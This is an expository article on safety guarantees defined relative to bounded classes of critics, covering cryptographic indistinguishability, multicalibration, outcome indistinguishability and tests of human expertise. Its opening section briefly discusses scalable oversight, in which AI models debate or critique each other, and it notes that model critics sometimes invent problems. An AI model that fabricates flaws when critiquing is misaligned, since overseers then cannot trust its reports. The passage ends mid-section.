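# Safety guarantees defined relative to a computationally bounded class of critics

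## What it means to be correct relative to a class of critics

In theoretical computer science, a *relative guarantee* for a system is a promise that no critic from a stated class can show the system's output to be wrong by more than a small margin, usually written ε. An *absolute guarantee* is a promise that the output is right. A *critic* is any procedure that tries to show that an output is wrong, such as a statistical test, a program or a rival AI model. The *class* is the set of critics that the promise covers, usually those within some limit on computing power. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s. Researchers have since applied it to predictions about individual people, to degrees of belief in unproved mathematical statements (where the critics are traders with limited computing time) and to the supervision of AI systems.

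An output can meet the relative standard and completely fail the absolute one. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a world in which every outcome is certain in advance. In a medical version, half of all patients are bound to survive five years and half are bound to die, but no efficient procedure can use their records to tell the two groups apart. Suppose a predictor, meaning a function that assigns each case a probability that some event happens, gives every patient a 1/2 chance of survival. It is wrong about every patient, since each patient's true probability is 0 or 1, but no efficient critic can use the records to refute it, because such a critic cannot distinguish the real outcomes from coin flips.

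To measure a critic's success, theorists put it through a blind test. The critic receives either a real record or one that a model has generated, and it accepts or rejects. A critic with this task is a *distinguisher*. Its *advantage* is the gap between its two acceptance rates:

advantage of D = | Pr[D accepts a real record] − Pr[D accepts a model-made record] |

Suppose a critic accepts 52% of real records and 50% of model-made ones, giving it an advantage of 0.02. That is within a guarantee of ε = 0.05 but violates one of ε = 0.01. If a coin flip decides which kind of record the critic gets, and acceptance counts as a guess of "real", the critic guesses right 51% of the time. A critic that accepts everything or nothing has an advantage of zero.

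Limits on a critic's computing power usually take one of two forms. The first is a limit on *circuit size*, the number of elementary operations in a fixed computation, such as the AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit for inputs of one length. A class might contain every circuit with at most a million gates. The second is a requirement that the critic run in *polynomial time*, which means its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input length makes an n² algorithm take four times as long, whereas a 2ⁿ algorithm takes twice as long with every added bit. A critic may also have an *oracle*, a source that answers a question in one step, however hard the question is. In work on AI oversight, the oracle often represents a human judgment.

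People who oversee AI want relative guarantees because checking the truth directly may be too expensive, whereas they can run critics. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write legal contracts. Having a person carefully read a whole contract to produce one training label would be unreasonably expensive, but a second model can search the contract for faults, so a person has to judge only the disputed passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that model-written critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invent problems. Such methods are called *scalable oversight* and are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using these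 protocols in production.

### Origins in cryptography

The idea comes from work on encryption. Around 1980, the leading public-key schemes relied on functions that are hard to invert without a secret key. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, pointed out that an eavesdropper who cannot recover a message encrypted this way may still be able to compute some fact about it. In poker played over the telephone, one of their applications, leaking even a hidden card's suit would make the game unfair.

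They therefore asked for more than a function that is hard to invert. If someone without the encrypted text could guess a yes-or-no fact about the original message with probability p, an adversary has an "ε advantage" when the encrypted text raises its chance of guessing right above p + ε. A scheme is ε-secure if the adversary has no such advantage for any fact that is easy to compute from the message. (This scale differs from the one above. The critic with rates of 52% and 50% guesses right 51% of the time, so its edge over a coin flip is 0.01, half its advantage as a distinguisher.) Later the same year, Yao (1982), in *Theory and application of trapdoor functions*, proposed a theory of the information that a feasible computation can obtain.

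The notion that came out of this work is *computational indistinguishability*. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, defines it for two sources of strings, Xₙ and Yₙ, where n is the length. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time distinguisher D and every polynomial p,

| Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1] | < 1/p(n)

once n is large enough. Here an output of 1 means acceptance, and D may toss coins. Cryptographers call an advantage that shrinks this fast *negligible*.

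Randomness is the standard example. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time critic, or distinguisher, can tell from a truly random one. One construction in Goldreich's survey repeatedly squares a number modulo N, the product of two suitable primes, and outputs the last binary digit each time. Because only the seed is random, a generator that turns 128 bits into 256 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A critic with unlimited time could list the output for every seed and accept only strings on the list. It would accept everything the generator makes and almost nothing that is truly random, an advantage close to 1. A polynomial-time critic cannot compile the list, and the string counts as random relative to the class of such critics even though it is not truly random.

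Programmers had long judged generators by fixed sets of statistical tests. Goldreich objects that passing such tests does not justify the belief that an application will run as well on the generator's output as on true randomness. A definition that covers every efficient test does justify that belief. If an efficient program behaved noticeably differently on pseudorandom input, the program would itself be a distinguisher, which the definition rules out. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. The existence of one-way functions is an unproven assumption, and proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method of solution.

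### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

Two relative guarantees with the same ε can differ greatly in strength, depending on which critics are in the class, what they are allowed to see, which side moves first, and whether the guarantee holds on each question or only on average.

Goldreich argues that designers can defensibly make assumptions only about an attacker's computing ability, not its strategy, because attackers will try exactly what the designer dismissed. Security is therefore defined against classes such as "all polynomial-time algorithms" rather than lists of known attacks. Designers must also choose a class when the opponent is an AI model that argues for a false answer. A protocol is *sound* if false claims do not win, and Chen and colleagues distinguish *statistical* soundness, which holds even against cheaters with unlimited computing power, from *computational* soundness,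 which holds only against polynomial-time cheaters. Protocols can be more efficient when they only need to withstand the narrower class. In one of their settings, the computational version needs a constant number of rounds, while the number of rounds in the statistical version grows with the depth of the computation under review.

The number of records a critic may see matters as much as its running time. A critic that accepts 52% of records from one source and 50% from another learns little from one record. With 2,500 records that all come from the same source, the expected gap is 50 acceptances against a typical random scatter of 25, so a simple count identifies the source about 84% of the time. When the sources can be sampled efficiently, a standard argument in Goldreich's survey shows that m records can multiply the best single-record advantage by at most about m. A negligible advantage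 therefore stays negligible, but a fixed advantage of 0.02 soon becomes large as m grows.

A critic may also be allowed to choose the inputs it tests. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random ones, even when it can request the function's value at any points it chooses. A critic with the program's source code has still more access, since it can study the code as well as run it.

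### Who moves first

Even if for every critic there is some output that withstands it, there may be no single output that withstands every critic. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to another, but no move beats both of the others.

Skórski (2015), in *A New Approximate Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*, calls the two claims the "Weak Statement" and the "Dream Statement". With A for an algorithm in the class, X for the object under test and v(A, X) for the algorithm's success against it, they read:

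- Weak Statement: for every A there is an X with v(A, X) ≤ c.
- Dream Statement: there is an X such that, for every A, v(A, X) ≤ c.

A user needs the Dream Statement whenever the output is released before the critics arrive, as happens with attacks on ciphers. Under the Weak Statement, whoever supplies the output must already know the critic, and a new critic may require a new output. Game theorists call the player who commits first the *leader* and the player who sees that commitment and then replies the *follower*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms for debates between AI models.

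The Weak Statement is often trivial. If every circuit of size s gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least 1% of inputs, then for any one circuit we can collect 2% of all inputs, half that it gets wrong and half that it gets right. The circuit does no better than a coin flip on that collection. A different circuit errs on different inputs and needs a different collection. The hardcore lemma, which Impagliazzo first proved in 1995, gives a single collection on which every circuit up to a size somewhat smaller than s does little better than a coin flip.

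The usual way to get from the weak form to the strong one is von Neumann's min-max theorem. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, and both may randomise over their moves, the order in which they commit doesn't matter. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks at random loses nothing by announcing it. Limits on computing power break this symmetry, because a random mixture of many small circuits may be too large to belong to the class. Proofs therefore replace the full mixture with a shorter one, and as a result they cover only smaller critics. In the version of the hardcore lemma that Skórski re-proves, the premise concerns circuits of size s, but the conclusion covers only circuits of size about s·δ²/log(1/h), where h is the share of inputs in the hard collection and δ measures how much better than a coin flip the critics may still do. For h = 0.02 and δ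 = 0.1, the critics in the conclusion are several hundred times smaller than those in the premise, ignoring constant factors.

This accounting is easy to get wrong. Skórski's *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) corrects a 2014 theorem of Jetchev and Pietrzak that relied on the min-max switch. Among other errors, the theorem gave one factor in the computational overhead as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 times larger at ε = 0.01. Skórski found that, with the corrected bound, the security analysis of one stream cipher guaranteed no meaningful security when the cipher was built from AES, the standard block cipher.

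The order also matters in practice in other parts of cryptography. Some definitions of a secure protocol require a *simulator* that reproduces, in an idealised setting, whatever an attacker achieves in the real one. *Simulatable security for quantum protocols* notes that both orders are in common use. Some definitions let the simulator depend on the environment that tests it, while others require one simulator for all environments. The second order is stricter, and it was needed in every proof the paper's author knew of that secure protocols stay secure when run side by side.

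What can be guaranteed also depends on whether the size limit on critics is fixed in advance or can vary with the function being simulated. The regularity lemma of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) concerns simulators, circuits that imitate an arbitrarily complex function by giving probabilities for its values. For every function and every size s, there is a simulator of size about s/ε² that no distinguisher of size s can tell from the function with advantage greater than ε. This simulator is larger than its critics, and several arguments suggested that it had to be. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) got around those arguments by letting s depend on the function. A simulator of size s can then withstand every distinguisher of size up to s¹⁰⁰, a result that *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) restates. However, s may be enormous. At ε =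 0.1, Dwork and Tankala's upper bound on s is n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰, which is polynomial in n but far beyond any computer.

### Each question, or the average

A critic's advantage is an average over cases. The critic with rates of 52% and 50% has an advantage of 0.02, which could come from having a slight edge on every case, or from having no edge on 98% of cases and perfectly separating real from model-made records on the other 2%. In the second situation, the model fails completely on one case in fifty.

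An average also depends on a distribution that somebody has to choose. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns that for some problems average-case analysis encourages "overfitting" to a particular assumption about the inputs. If an opponent picks the questions, a good average gives little assurance, and a *worst-case* guarantee, which holds on every question, is more useful. A cipher designer, however, needs the attacker's problem to be hard on typical inputs, not just in the worst case. Goldwasser and Micali noted that some problems are hard on particular inputs but easy on most, and a cipher that relied on such a problem would protect very few messages.

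A worst-case guarantee can be probabilistic if the randomness comes from the check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule from a language model contains a conflict. The schedule has J requirements, and the organizer tests one at random. Any schedule with a conflict fails that test with probability at least 1/J. For J = 200 that is only half a percent, but the odds improve quickly when errors are common. If one requirement in ten fails, thirty independent random tests all pass only about 4% of the time, assuming the organizer makes no mistakes. These probabilities come from the organizer's random choices, so they apply to each bad schedule individually and require no assumption about which schedules the model tends to produce.

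## Multicalibration, or being right on every group a simple test can pick out

*Multicalibration* is a relative guarantee that predictions are right, on average, within every group that a simple test can pick out, so a good overall average can't hide errors on these groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Their example is a lender that predicts who will repay a mortgage. Few people in one disadvantaged community are likely to repay, so a learning algorithm tuned for profit might concentrate on other applicants and give everyone in this community the same low probability. That probability can be correct for the community as a whole, but the members who would have repaid still don't get mortgages.

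### From calibration to multicalibration

Multicalibration strengthens an older requirement called calibration. A predictor is *calibrated* if the event happens in a fraction v of the cases to which it assigns probability v. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) describes a hospital that uses a risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. If the score is calibrated, about 30% of the patients who score 0.3 have the adverse outcome. The score may still be too high for older patients and too low for those from a particular clinic, as long as the errors cancel. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve, because giving everyone the population's average rate satisfies it.

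To state the stronger requirement, write xᵢ for the prediction about person i, and p*ᵢ for that person's true probability given the available information. For a group S and a predicted value v, let S_v be the members of S who receive the prediction v:

S_v = { i in S : xᵢ = v }

The predictor is α-calibrated on S if, for every v,

| v − (average of p*ᵢ over S_v) | ≤ α

The definition allows exceptions covering up to a fraction α of S, since some of the sets S_v are too small to estimate. A predictor is *α-multicalibrated* on a collection of groups C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C.

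The definition splits each group by predicted value because errors within a group can cancel out. Suppose everyone in S has a true chance of 1/2. A predictor that gives half of them a 1 and the other half a 0 has the right average over S, but every prediction is off by 1/2.

Each critic consists of a group and a predicted value v, and it succeeds if the true average in S_v is more than α away from v. The strength of the class depends on which programs may define a group. They might be conjunctions of four attributes (say, self-employed, over 60, living in a city and with no earlier loans), small decision trees, or all circuits up to some size. Such a program takes a person's record as input, but not the outcome. The groups can overlap and need not involve race, sex or any other protected attribute. A single predictor has to withstand every critic in the class, so this is the stronger kind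 of guarantee, in which the output is fixed before the critic is chosen.

The class has to leave out groups that can be identified only in hindsight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that A's sunny days were just as sunny as B's, so they should not have been given a higher chance of rain. The forecast was wrong on that group of days, but nobody could have picked them out in advance. Accuracy on every group would essentially require perfect predictions, which no learner can achieve from a limited sample.

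### The audit-and-correct loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated predictor for any collection of sufficiently large groups. Leaving out some rounding, it works as follows:

1. Give everyone a prediction of 1/2.
2. Search the groups and predicted values for a set S_v, not too small, whose average outcome differs noticeably from its average prediction.
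3. Add the difference, Δ, to the prediction of everyone in that set, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such set is left.

Suppose that at some point 200 borrowers all have a prediction of 0.3 and 60 of them repay, so the forecast is calibrated. But the 200 consist of 50 borrowers with a true chance of 0.9 and 150 with a true chance of 0.1, which gives the same expected total, 45 + 15 = 60. The squared distances between predictions and true probabilities add up to 50 × 0.6² + 150 × 0.2² = 18 + 6 = 24. If a program in the class can identify the 50, the loop raises their predictions to 0.9, their true average, which reduces the sum of squared distances to 6. The other 150 are now the only borrowers with a prediction of 0.3. As long as C includes the whole population as a group, the loop can detect their error by checking everyone who still has that prediction,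 without a program that identifies them. It then lowers their predictions to 0.1, and the sum falls to 0.

The loop always stops, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a textbook draft, gives the core of the argument: shifting all predictions by their average error Δ lowers the mean squared error by exactly Δ². For a set of n people, the calculation is

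Σ(p* − x)² − Σ(p* − x − Δ)² = 2Δ·Σ(p* − x) − nΔ² = 2nΔ² − nΔ² = nΔ²

In the example, the two corrections reduce the total squared error by 50 × 0.6² = 18 and 150 × 0.2² = 6. Limiting predictions to between 0 and 1 never increases this error, since the true probabilities lie in that range.

A real learner doesn't know the true probabilities and must estimate each average from data, so Δ is only approximate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that each correction still lowers the total by at least α²/16 for each person in the corrected set. With N people, the total starts at N/4 or less, because every first prediction is 1/2, and it cannot fall below zero. The loop skips very small sets, so each correction lowers the total by at least a fixed amount. There are therefore at most a constant times 1/(α⁴γ) corrections, where γ is the share of the population in the smallest group. This limit doesn't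 depend on how many groups C contains or how complicated the true probabilities are.

Multicalibration can still leave large errors in place. If every group in C contains one borrower of the first kind for every three of the second, the average chance in each group is 0.3 and the loop makes no corrections. The predictor passes even though it is 0.6 too low for 50 borrowers and 0.2 too high for the other 150. A crude test helps only a little. Suppose one program picks out 80 borrowers, 40 of each kind. Their average chance is 0.5, and the average for the remaining 120 is about 0.17. After the loop moves both sets to their averages, about 18.7 of the original 24 in total squared error remains, and no critic in the class can detect it.

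### What the guarantee costs

The finished predictor is a chain of corrections, each containing a copy of the program that identifies the group, a check on the current prediction, and an addition. If circuits of size s can identify the groups, the predictor's size is at most a constant times s/(α⁴γ). For α = γ = 0.1 that is 100,000 times s, ignoring the constant, and halving α multiplies the bound by 16. So a multicalibrated predictor of manageable size exists even when the true probabilities follow no simple rule, but it may have to be much larger than its critics.

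The regularity lemma of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan is closely related, and its simulators are also larger than the distinguishers they withstand. If the loop ignores predicted values and corrects only each group's overall average, it becomes an algorithm that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had already discovered, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. The true probabilities correspond to the complicated function, the predictor to the simulator, and the groups to the distinguishers. Getting only the group averages right is a weaker goal, and it takes only about 1/α²γ corrections.

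The loop also needs data on people whose outcomes are known. The original bound is O(log|C| / α^5.5 γ^1.5) people, where |C| is the number of groups. If each record holds 100 yes-or-no attributes, conjunctions of four attributes can define about 63 million groups. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 18, so a rich class requires little extra data. Precision requires far more, since the remaining factor is 10 million at α = γ = 0.1. Later algorithms need much less data, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) puts the best possible dependence on the error ε at about 1/ε³.

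The loop reuses its data. Each correction changes the sets S_v, so later checks depend on the answers to earlier ones, and the loop could fit accidents of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk with a technique from data privacy research. The loop submits its current guess for a set. If the guess is close enough, the reply only confirms that. Otherwise, the reply is the set's average with a little noise added. Little information about individual records leaks into the predictor, so its accuracy carries over to people outside the sample.

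Running time is a more serious obstacle, since the basic loop may have to go through all 63 million groups before it finds one that fails. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding a failing group without trying them all is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to a known problem called *weak agnostic learning*. A weak agnostic learner receives labelled examples. If some test in the class has at least a certain correlation with the labels, the learner must return a rule that also correlates with them, though perhaps more weakly. The rule need not belong to the class, and "agnostic" means that nobody assumes any test fits the labels well. To search for a failing group, one labels each person who has a given prediction with the gap between that prediction and the outcome. A group with a calibration error then correlates with the labels, and the learner's rule shows which way to move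 the predictions. Conversely, anyone who can efficiently produce multicalibrated predictors for a class can use them to build a weak agnostic learner for it.

Multicalibration is therefore practical for classes with a fast learner, even when the number of groups is enormous. Other classes probably have no such learner. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time needed in general grows at least as fast as some fixed power of |C|. A predictor may then have a flaw that a very simple critic would expose, even though nobody can find that critic in reasonable time.

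Auditing an existing predictor can be harder than training a new one. Okoroafor considers a regulator who wants to estimate a predictor's total multicalibration error, which is the largest sum of errors that any single group has across all predicted values. This estimate is NP-hard even for some classes where a program can quickly find the group that best fits a set of labels, so no efficient method exists for them unless P = NP. The training loop can handle one predicted value at a time, but the regulator has to find one group that does badly across all of them. Predictions for that group may be too high at some values and too low at others, and the number of such patterns doubles with each additional value. If the regulator may instead choose a different group for each value, the estimate becomes easy.

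A predictor can be made multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy, at least when α is small. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing predictor, such as a neural network, can be turned into a multicalibrated one whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is higher by less than 6α. This bound is 0.06 at α = 0.01, but at α = 0.1 it is 0.6, which gives no assurance because a predictor that always answers 1/2 has a squared distance of at most 0.25. If the corrections change the predictions substantially, they make them more accurate. Later work on *omniprediction* extends such results to many other measures of error.

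### Which quantities a predictor can calibrate

A probability is the average of a yes-or-no outcome. Forecasters may also want to predict how widely outcomes vary, or how bad the worst cases will be. *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) shows that calibration is the wrong test for some of these quantities. For example, a firm might predict the variance of repair costs for two types of machine. Repairs to the first type always cost 0 and repairs to the second always cost 1, in thousands of dollars. The variance is 0 for each type, so a perfect predictor outputs 0 for every machine. But if the firm owns equal numbers of both, the costs of all machines with a prediction of 0 have a variance of 1/4, so the perfect predictor fails the calibration test. Averages don't have this problem, because if two groups each have an average of 0.3, so does any mixture of them.

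Noarov and Roth prove that, under mild technical conditions, multicalibration is possible for a quantity exactly when the quantity is *elicitable*, meaning that some penalty has its lowest expected value when the forecaster reports the true quantity. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean, and quantiles such as the median have one too. No such penalty exists for variance or for *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases, which banking regulators use to calculate how much capital banks must hold. A predictor can still calibrate variance jointly with the mean, and conditional value at risk jointly with the matching quantile. In the example, the two types of machine have different predicted means, so a joint test never pools them. Anyone who designs a class of critics therefore has to check first that a perfect output would pass their tests.

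### Human experts as critics outside the class

A doctor may be a critic from outside the class, either because the doctor knows something that is missing from the records or because the doctor applies a rule that no program in the class can express. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a test for such critics. Given a class F of algorithms, they divide the cases into subsets S on which every algorithm f in F is nearly useless:

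| Cov(f(X), Y | X in S) | ≤ α

Here X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome, and Cov is the covariance, which is near zero when two quantities do not rise and fall together. Within such a subset, a constant forecast is almost as good as any algorithm in the class F. If an expert's opinion Ŷ still tracks the outcome there, it contains information that those algorithms do not capture. By the main theorem, a straight line fitted to predict Y from Ŷ within the subset has a mean squared error lower than that of every algorithm in F by at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

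The first experiment concerned atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. The class consisted of eight leading models from a public competition, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Eight radiologists had labelled a further 500 X-rays. The majority vote of five served as the truth, and the other three were the experts under test. Over all 500 images, radiologists and models performed about equally well. Alur and colleagues then grouped the images by the models' answers and found a subset of 148, or 29.6%, on which all eight models diagnosed a collapse every time. The published rates for this subset correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without it:

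| | Collapses found (of 106) | Patients correctly cleared (of 42) | Correct in total (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Replacing the models with a radiologist would hardly have reduced the number of mistakes, and using the second radiologist would have increased the number. The radiologists' opinions are still informative. When the first radiologist reported a collapse, the patient had one 79% of the time, compared with 49% when the radiologist did not. A forecast that uses those two figures has a mean squared error of about 0.187 on these patients, against 0.203 for a forecast that gives everyone the subset's average of 72%.

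The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no more information than the models did. Their advantage must come from how they read the images, and a ninth model might read them the same way. Radiologists may also share habits of judgment, in which case a truth label set by five of them would favour the other three. The pattern recurred for two of four other conditions, and the sample was too small to tell for the remaining two.

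A second experiment used a much larger class. Four sets of participants looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. One set had no training, and the others had first seen four, eight or twelve labelled examples. The class contained every regression tree (a sequence of branching questions that ends in a number) up to five questions deep, using 33 features of the photographs such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. A predictor trained to leave such trees little room for improvement was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of participants. Yet within each of the three subsets that the predictor could not divide further, the guesses of all four sets correlated with success. The participants saw the whole photograph, which gave them more information than the 33 features. Alur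 and colleagues caution that they could not fully verify that the subsets met the definition, so a tree in the class might have captured some of the same signal.

How much such a test can prove depends on the class. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom hospitals often use a risk score with nine inputs. The strongest test compares patients whose nine inputs are identical, because no algorithm restricted to those inputs can tell them apart. In a sample of 2,893 patients, this produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Physicians' decisions to admit or discharge added information on average, but the groups were too small to show for which patients. Comparing patients who have the same risk score gives much larger groups, but it only tests whether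 physicians add information to that score, not whether they add information to a better algorithm. As a compromise, the paper used regression trees up to three questions deep, which reduced more than 5,000 distinct patient profiles to seven subsets. The physicians' decisions still carried information about adverse events that no tree in that class could provide.

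## Outcome indistinguishability and how much the critic may see

*Outcome indistinguishability* guarantees that no critic in a given class can tell real outcomes from outcomes that a predictor generates. Multicalibration is a special case, in which the critics check averages over groups. Dwork and colleagues extended the idea to critics of any kind and worked out how the guarantee and the difficulty of achieving it change as critics see more of the predictor.

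Dwork and colleagues started by asking what a probability means for one person. A patient either survives five years or doesn't, and nobody can rerun those years to count how often each happens. If records contain only a few facts, such as age and tumour shape, many patients share the same record, and a 70% chance can mean that 70% of them survive. Once the record includes a genome, every patient is unique, so there is no group of matching patients to count. The researchers therefore treat the predictions as a model that produces outcomes, and ask whether observation can refute that model.

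### The definition

Draw a person i at random from the population. The real process, which the paper calls Nature, gives this person an outcome o*ᵢ of 0 or 1. The predictor p̃ instead produces an outcome õᵢ by flipping a coin that lands on 1 with probability p̃ᵢ. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, up to ε, if every critic A in the class satisfies

| Pr[A(i, o*ᵢ; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õᵢ; p̃) = 1] | ≤ ε

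An output of 1 means the critic accepts, and the p̃ after the semicolon stands for whatever access the critic has to the predictor. A predictor fails if a critic accepts its outcomes at a noticeably higher or lower rate than real ones.

The left-hand side is the critic's advantage, and a little algebra gives it a more useful form. With p*ᵢ for the true probability,

advantage of A = | average of (p*ᵢ − p̃ᵢ) · (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)) |

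So a critic gains only from people whose prediction is wrong and for whom its verdict depends on the outcome.

This formula shows why no efficient critic can refute the prediction of 1/2 for everyone in the opening medical example, where each patient's survival is certain in advance but unpredictable from the records. The natural critic guesses from the record whether the patient survives, and accepts if the outcome matches the guess. It accepts exactly half of the model-made records, whatever it guesses, and it accepts real records as often as its guesses are right. Its advantage is therefore its accuracy minus 1/2. To reach an advantage of 0.05, it would have to predict survival correctly for 55% of patients, which by assumption no efficient procedure can do. Other critics differ only in ignoring the outcome for some patients, which adds nothing to their advantage.

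A stricter definition would require that critics cannot tell the predictions from the true probabilities, even with the real outcome in hand. One very simple critic makes this unworkable. It receives an outcome o and a probability p, and rejects with probability |o − p|. In the example it always accepts the true probabilities, because each one equals the outcome, but it accepts a prediction of 1/2 only half the time. Dwork and colleagues prove that if outcomes are nearly certain in advance, any predictor that withstands this one critic must be close to the truth. Besides, nobody ever observes the true probabilities. Their definition therefore compares only outcomes. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used it inside a proof about debates between AI models.)

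### Four levels of access

Suppose a medical board audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board must decide whether the outcomes in a set of patient files are real or were generated from the program's estimates. With *no access*, it sees each patient's record and outcome but none of the program's predictions. With *sample access*, each file also contains the prediction for that patient. With *oracle access*, the board can run the program on any record, including those of patients who are not in the files. With *code access*, it receives the program's source code.

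Even sample access can let a board detect a flaw that it would miss with no access. The earlier predictor gives half of the people a 1 and the other half a 0, although everyone's true chance is 1/2. If it picks the halves at random, a board without access to the predictions finds nothing wrong. A board that sees them can accept only files with a prediction of 1 and an outcome of 0. The model never produces such a file, but a quarter of the real files fit this description, so the board's advantage is 0.25.

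Oracle access adds power only when the board can choose its queries after it opens a patient's file, for example by asking how the program would rate a similar patient. Suppose instead that the board must make all its queries beforehand and take notes that fit into t bits. For each of the 2ᵗ possible sets of notes, some sample-access critic of the same circuit size has those notes built in, so a predictor that withstands all sample-access circuits of that size also withstands a board with notes. A long questionnaire fixed in advance therefore gives the board no more power than a file of past predictions.

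### Groups as critics

No access corresponds to *multi-accuracy*, which requires the average prediction in every group of a collection to be within α of the true average. Each group S defines a critic that accepts a file exactly when the person belongs to S and the outcome is 1. The critic's advantage is the error in the group's average prediction times the group's share of the population. In the earlier example, 200 borrowers all had a prediction of 0.3, although 50 of them had a true chance of 0.9. The critic for those 50 accepts 22.5% of real files and 7.5% of model-made ones, so its advantage is 0.15, which equals the error of 0.6 times the share of 0.25.

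The translation also works in reverse. A critic A defines two groups of people, those whose files it accepts when the outcome is 1 and those whose files it accepts when the outcome is 0. If the predictor's average is within ε/2 of the truth on both groups, A's advantage is at most ε.

Sample access corresponds to multicalibration. The critic for a group S and a predicted value v accepts when the person is in S, the outcome is 1 and the prediction, after rounding, equals v. These critics are about as easy to compute as the groups, but the translation loses precision because a large error on a small slice of the population gives only a small advantage. With m possible predicted values and a smallest group of share γ, Dwork and colleagues need an advantage of at most α²γ/m to guarantee α-multicalibration. For α = γ = 0.1 and m = 10, that is 0.0001. The reverse translation loses less precision,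 since multicalibration to within ε/4 on the matching groups limits every critic's advantage to ε.

### What each level costs

A version of the audit-and-correct loop builds a predictor for any level of access. In each round it looks for a critic whose advantage exceeds ε. If it finds one, it adds (Δ/2) · (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)) to each person's prediction and searches again, where Δ is the rate at which the critic accepts real outcomes minus the rate at which it accepts model-made ones. Each correction lowers the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. That distance starts at 1/4 or less, so the loop makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 at ε = 0.1.

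This limit holds at all four levels. The size of the finished predictor, however, differs enormously:

| Access | Critics | Size of predictor that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| None, or sample | Circuits of size s | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle | Circuits of size s with at most q queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | Circuits whose size is a fixed power of d + n, where d is the record length and n the code length | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

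With sample access, each correction adds at most 3s gates to the predictor, for two copies of the critic (one for each possible outcome) and some arithmetic. The critic also needs the person's current prediction, which the circuit has already computed and can reuse. After 33 corrections the predictor is about 100 times as large as a critic.

A query concerns a different person, so the circuit has no answer ready. It needs a fresh copy of the entire current predictor for every query, in both copies of the critic, plus one more copy to supply the old prediction. If sₜ is the predictor's size after t corrections, then

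sₜ₊₁ ≤ 3s + (2q + 1) · sₜ

A single query per critic roughly triples the predictor's size at each correction, and ten queries multiply it by 21. At ε = 0.1, the bound on its size after 33 corrections is more than 10¹⁶ times s for one query and about 10⁴⁴ times s for ten. Letting critics query a predictor that is still under construction isn't circular, because in each round they query the current draft. If no critic succeeds against that draft, it is the finished predictor.

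When critics can read the predictor's code, their size may grow with the code's length. If a critic's size is the square of that length, each correction roughly squares the size of the predictor, so 33 corrections raise the original size to roughly the power 2³³ (about 8.6 billion). But code access requires such a large predictor only when critics can process a lot of the code. Dwork and colleagues also consider critics whose size, beyond a fixed amount s, grows a little more slowly than the square root of the code's length. Against these, a predictor of size about s/ε⁴ is enough.

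### A ladder of harder and harder problems

Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that no construction can avoid this explosion for oracle access, which the upper bounds alone do not show. Their proof assumes that it is hard to count *k-cliques*, which are sets of k points in a network with a link between every two of them (a 3-clique is a triangle).

The proof constructs a world in which the "people" are networks of n points, sorted into m blocks. In the lowest block, a person's outcome is one bit computed from the number of triangles in the network. In each higher block the cliques have one more point. There is one critic for each block, and its task is to check whether the outcome is correct:

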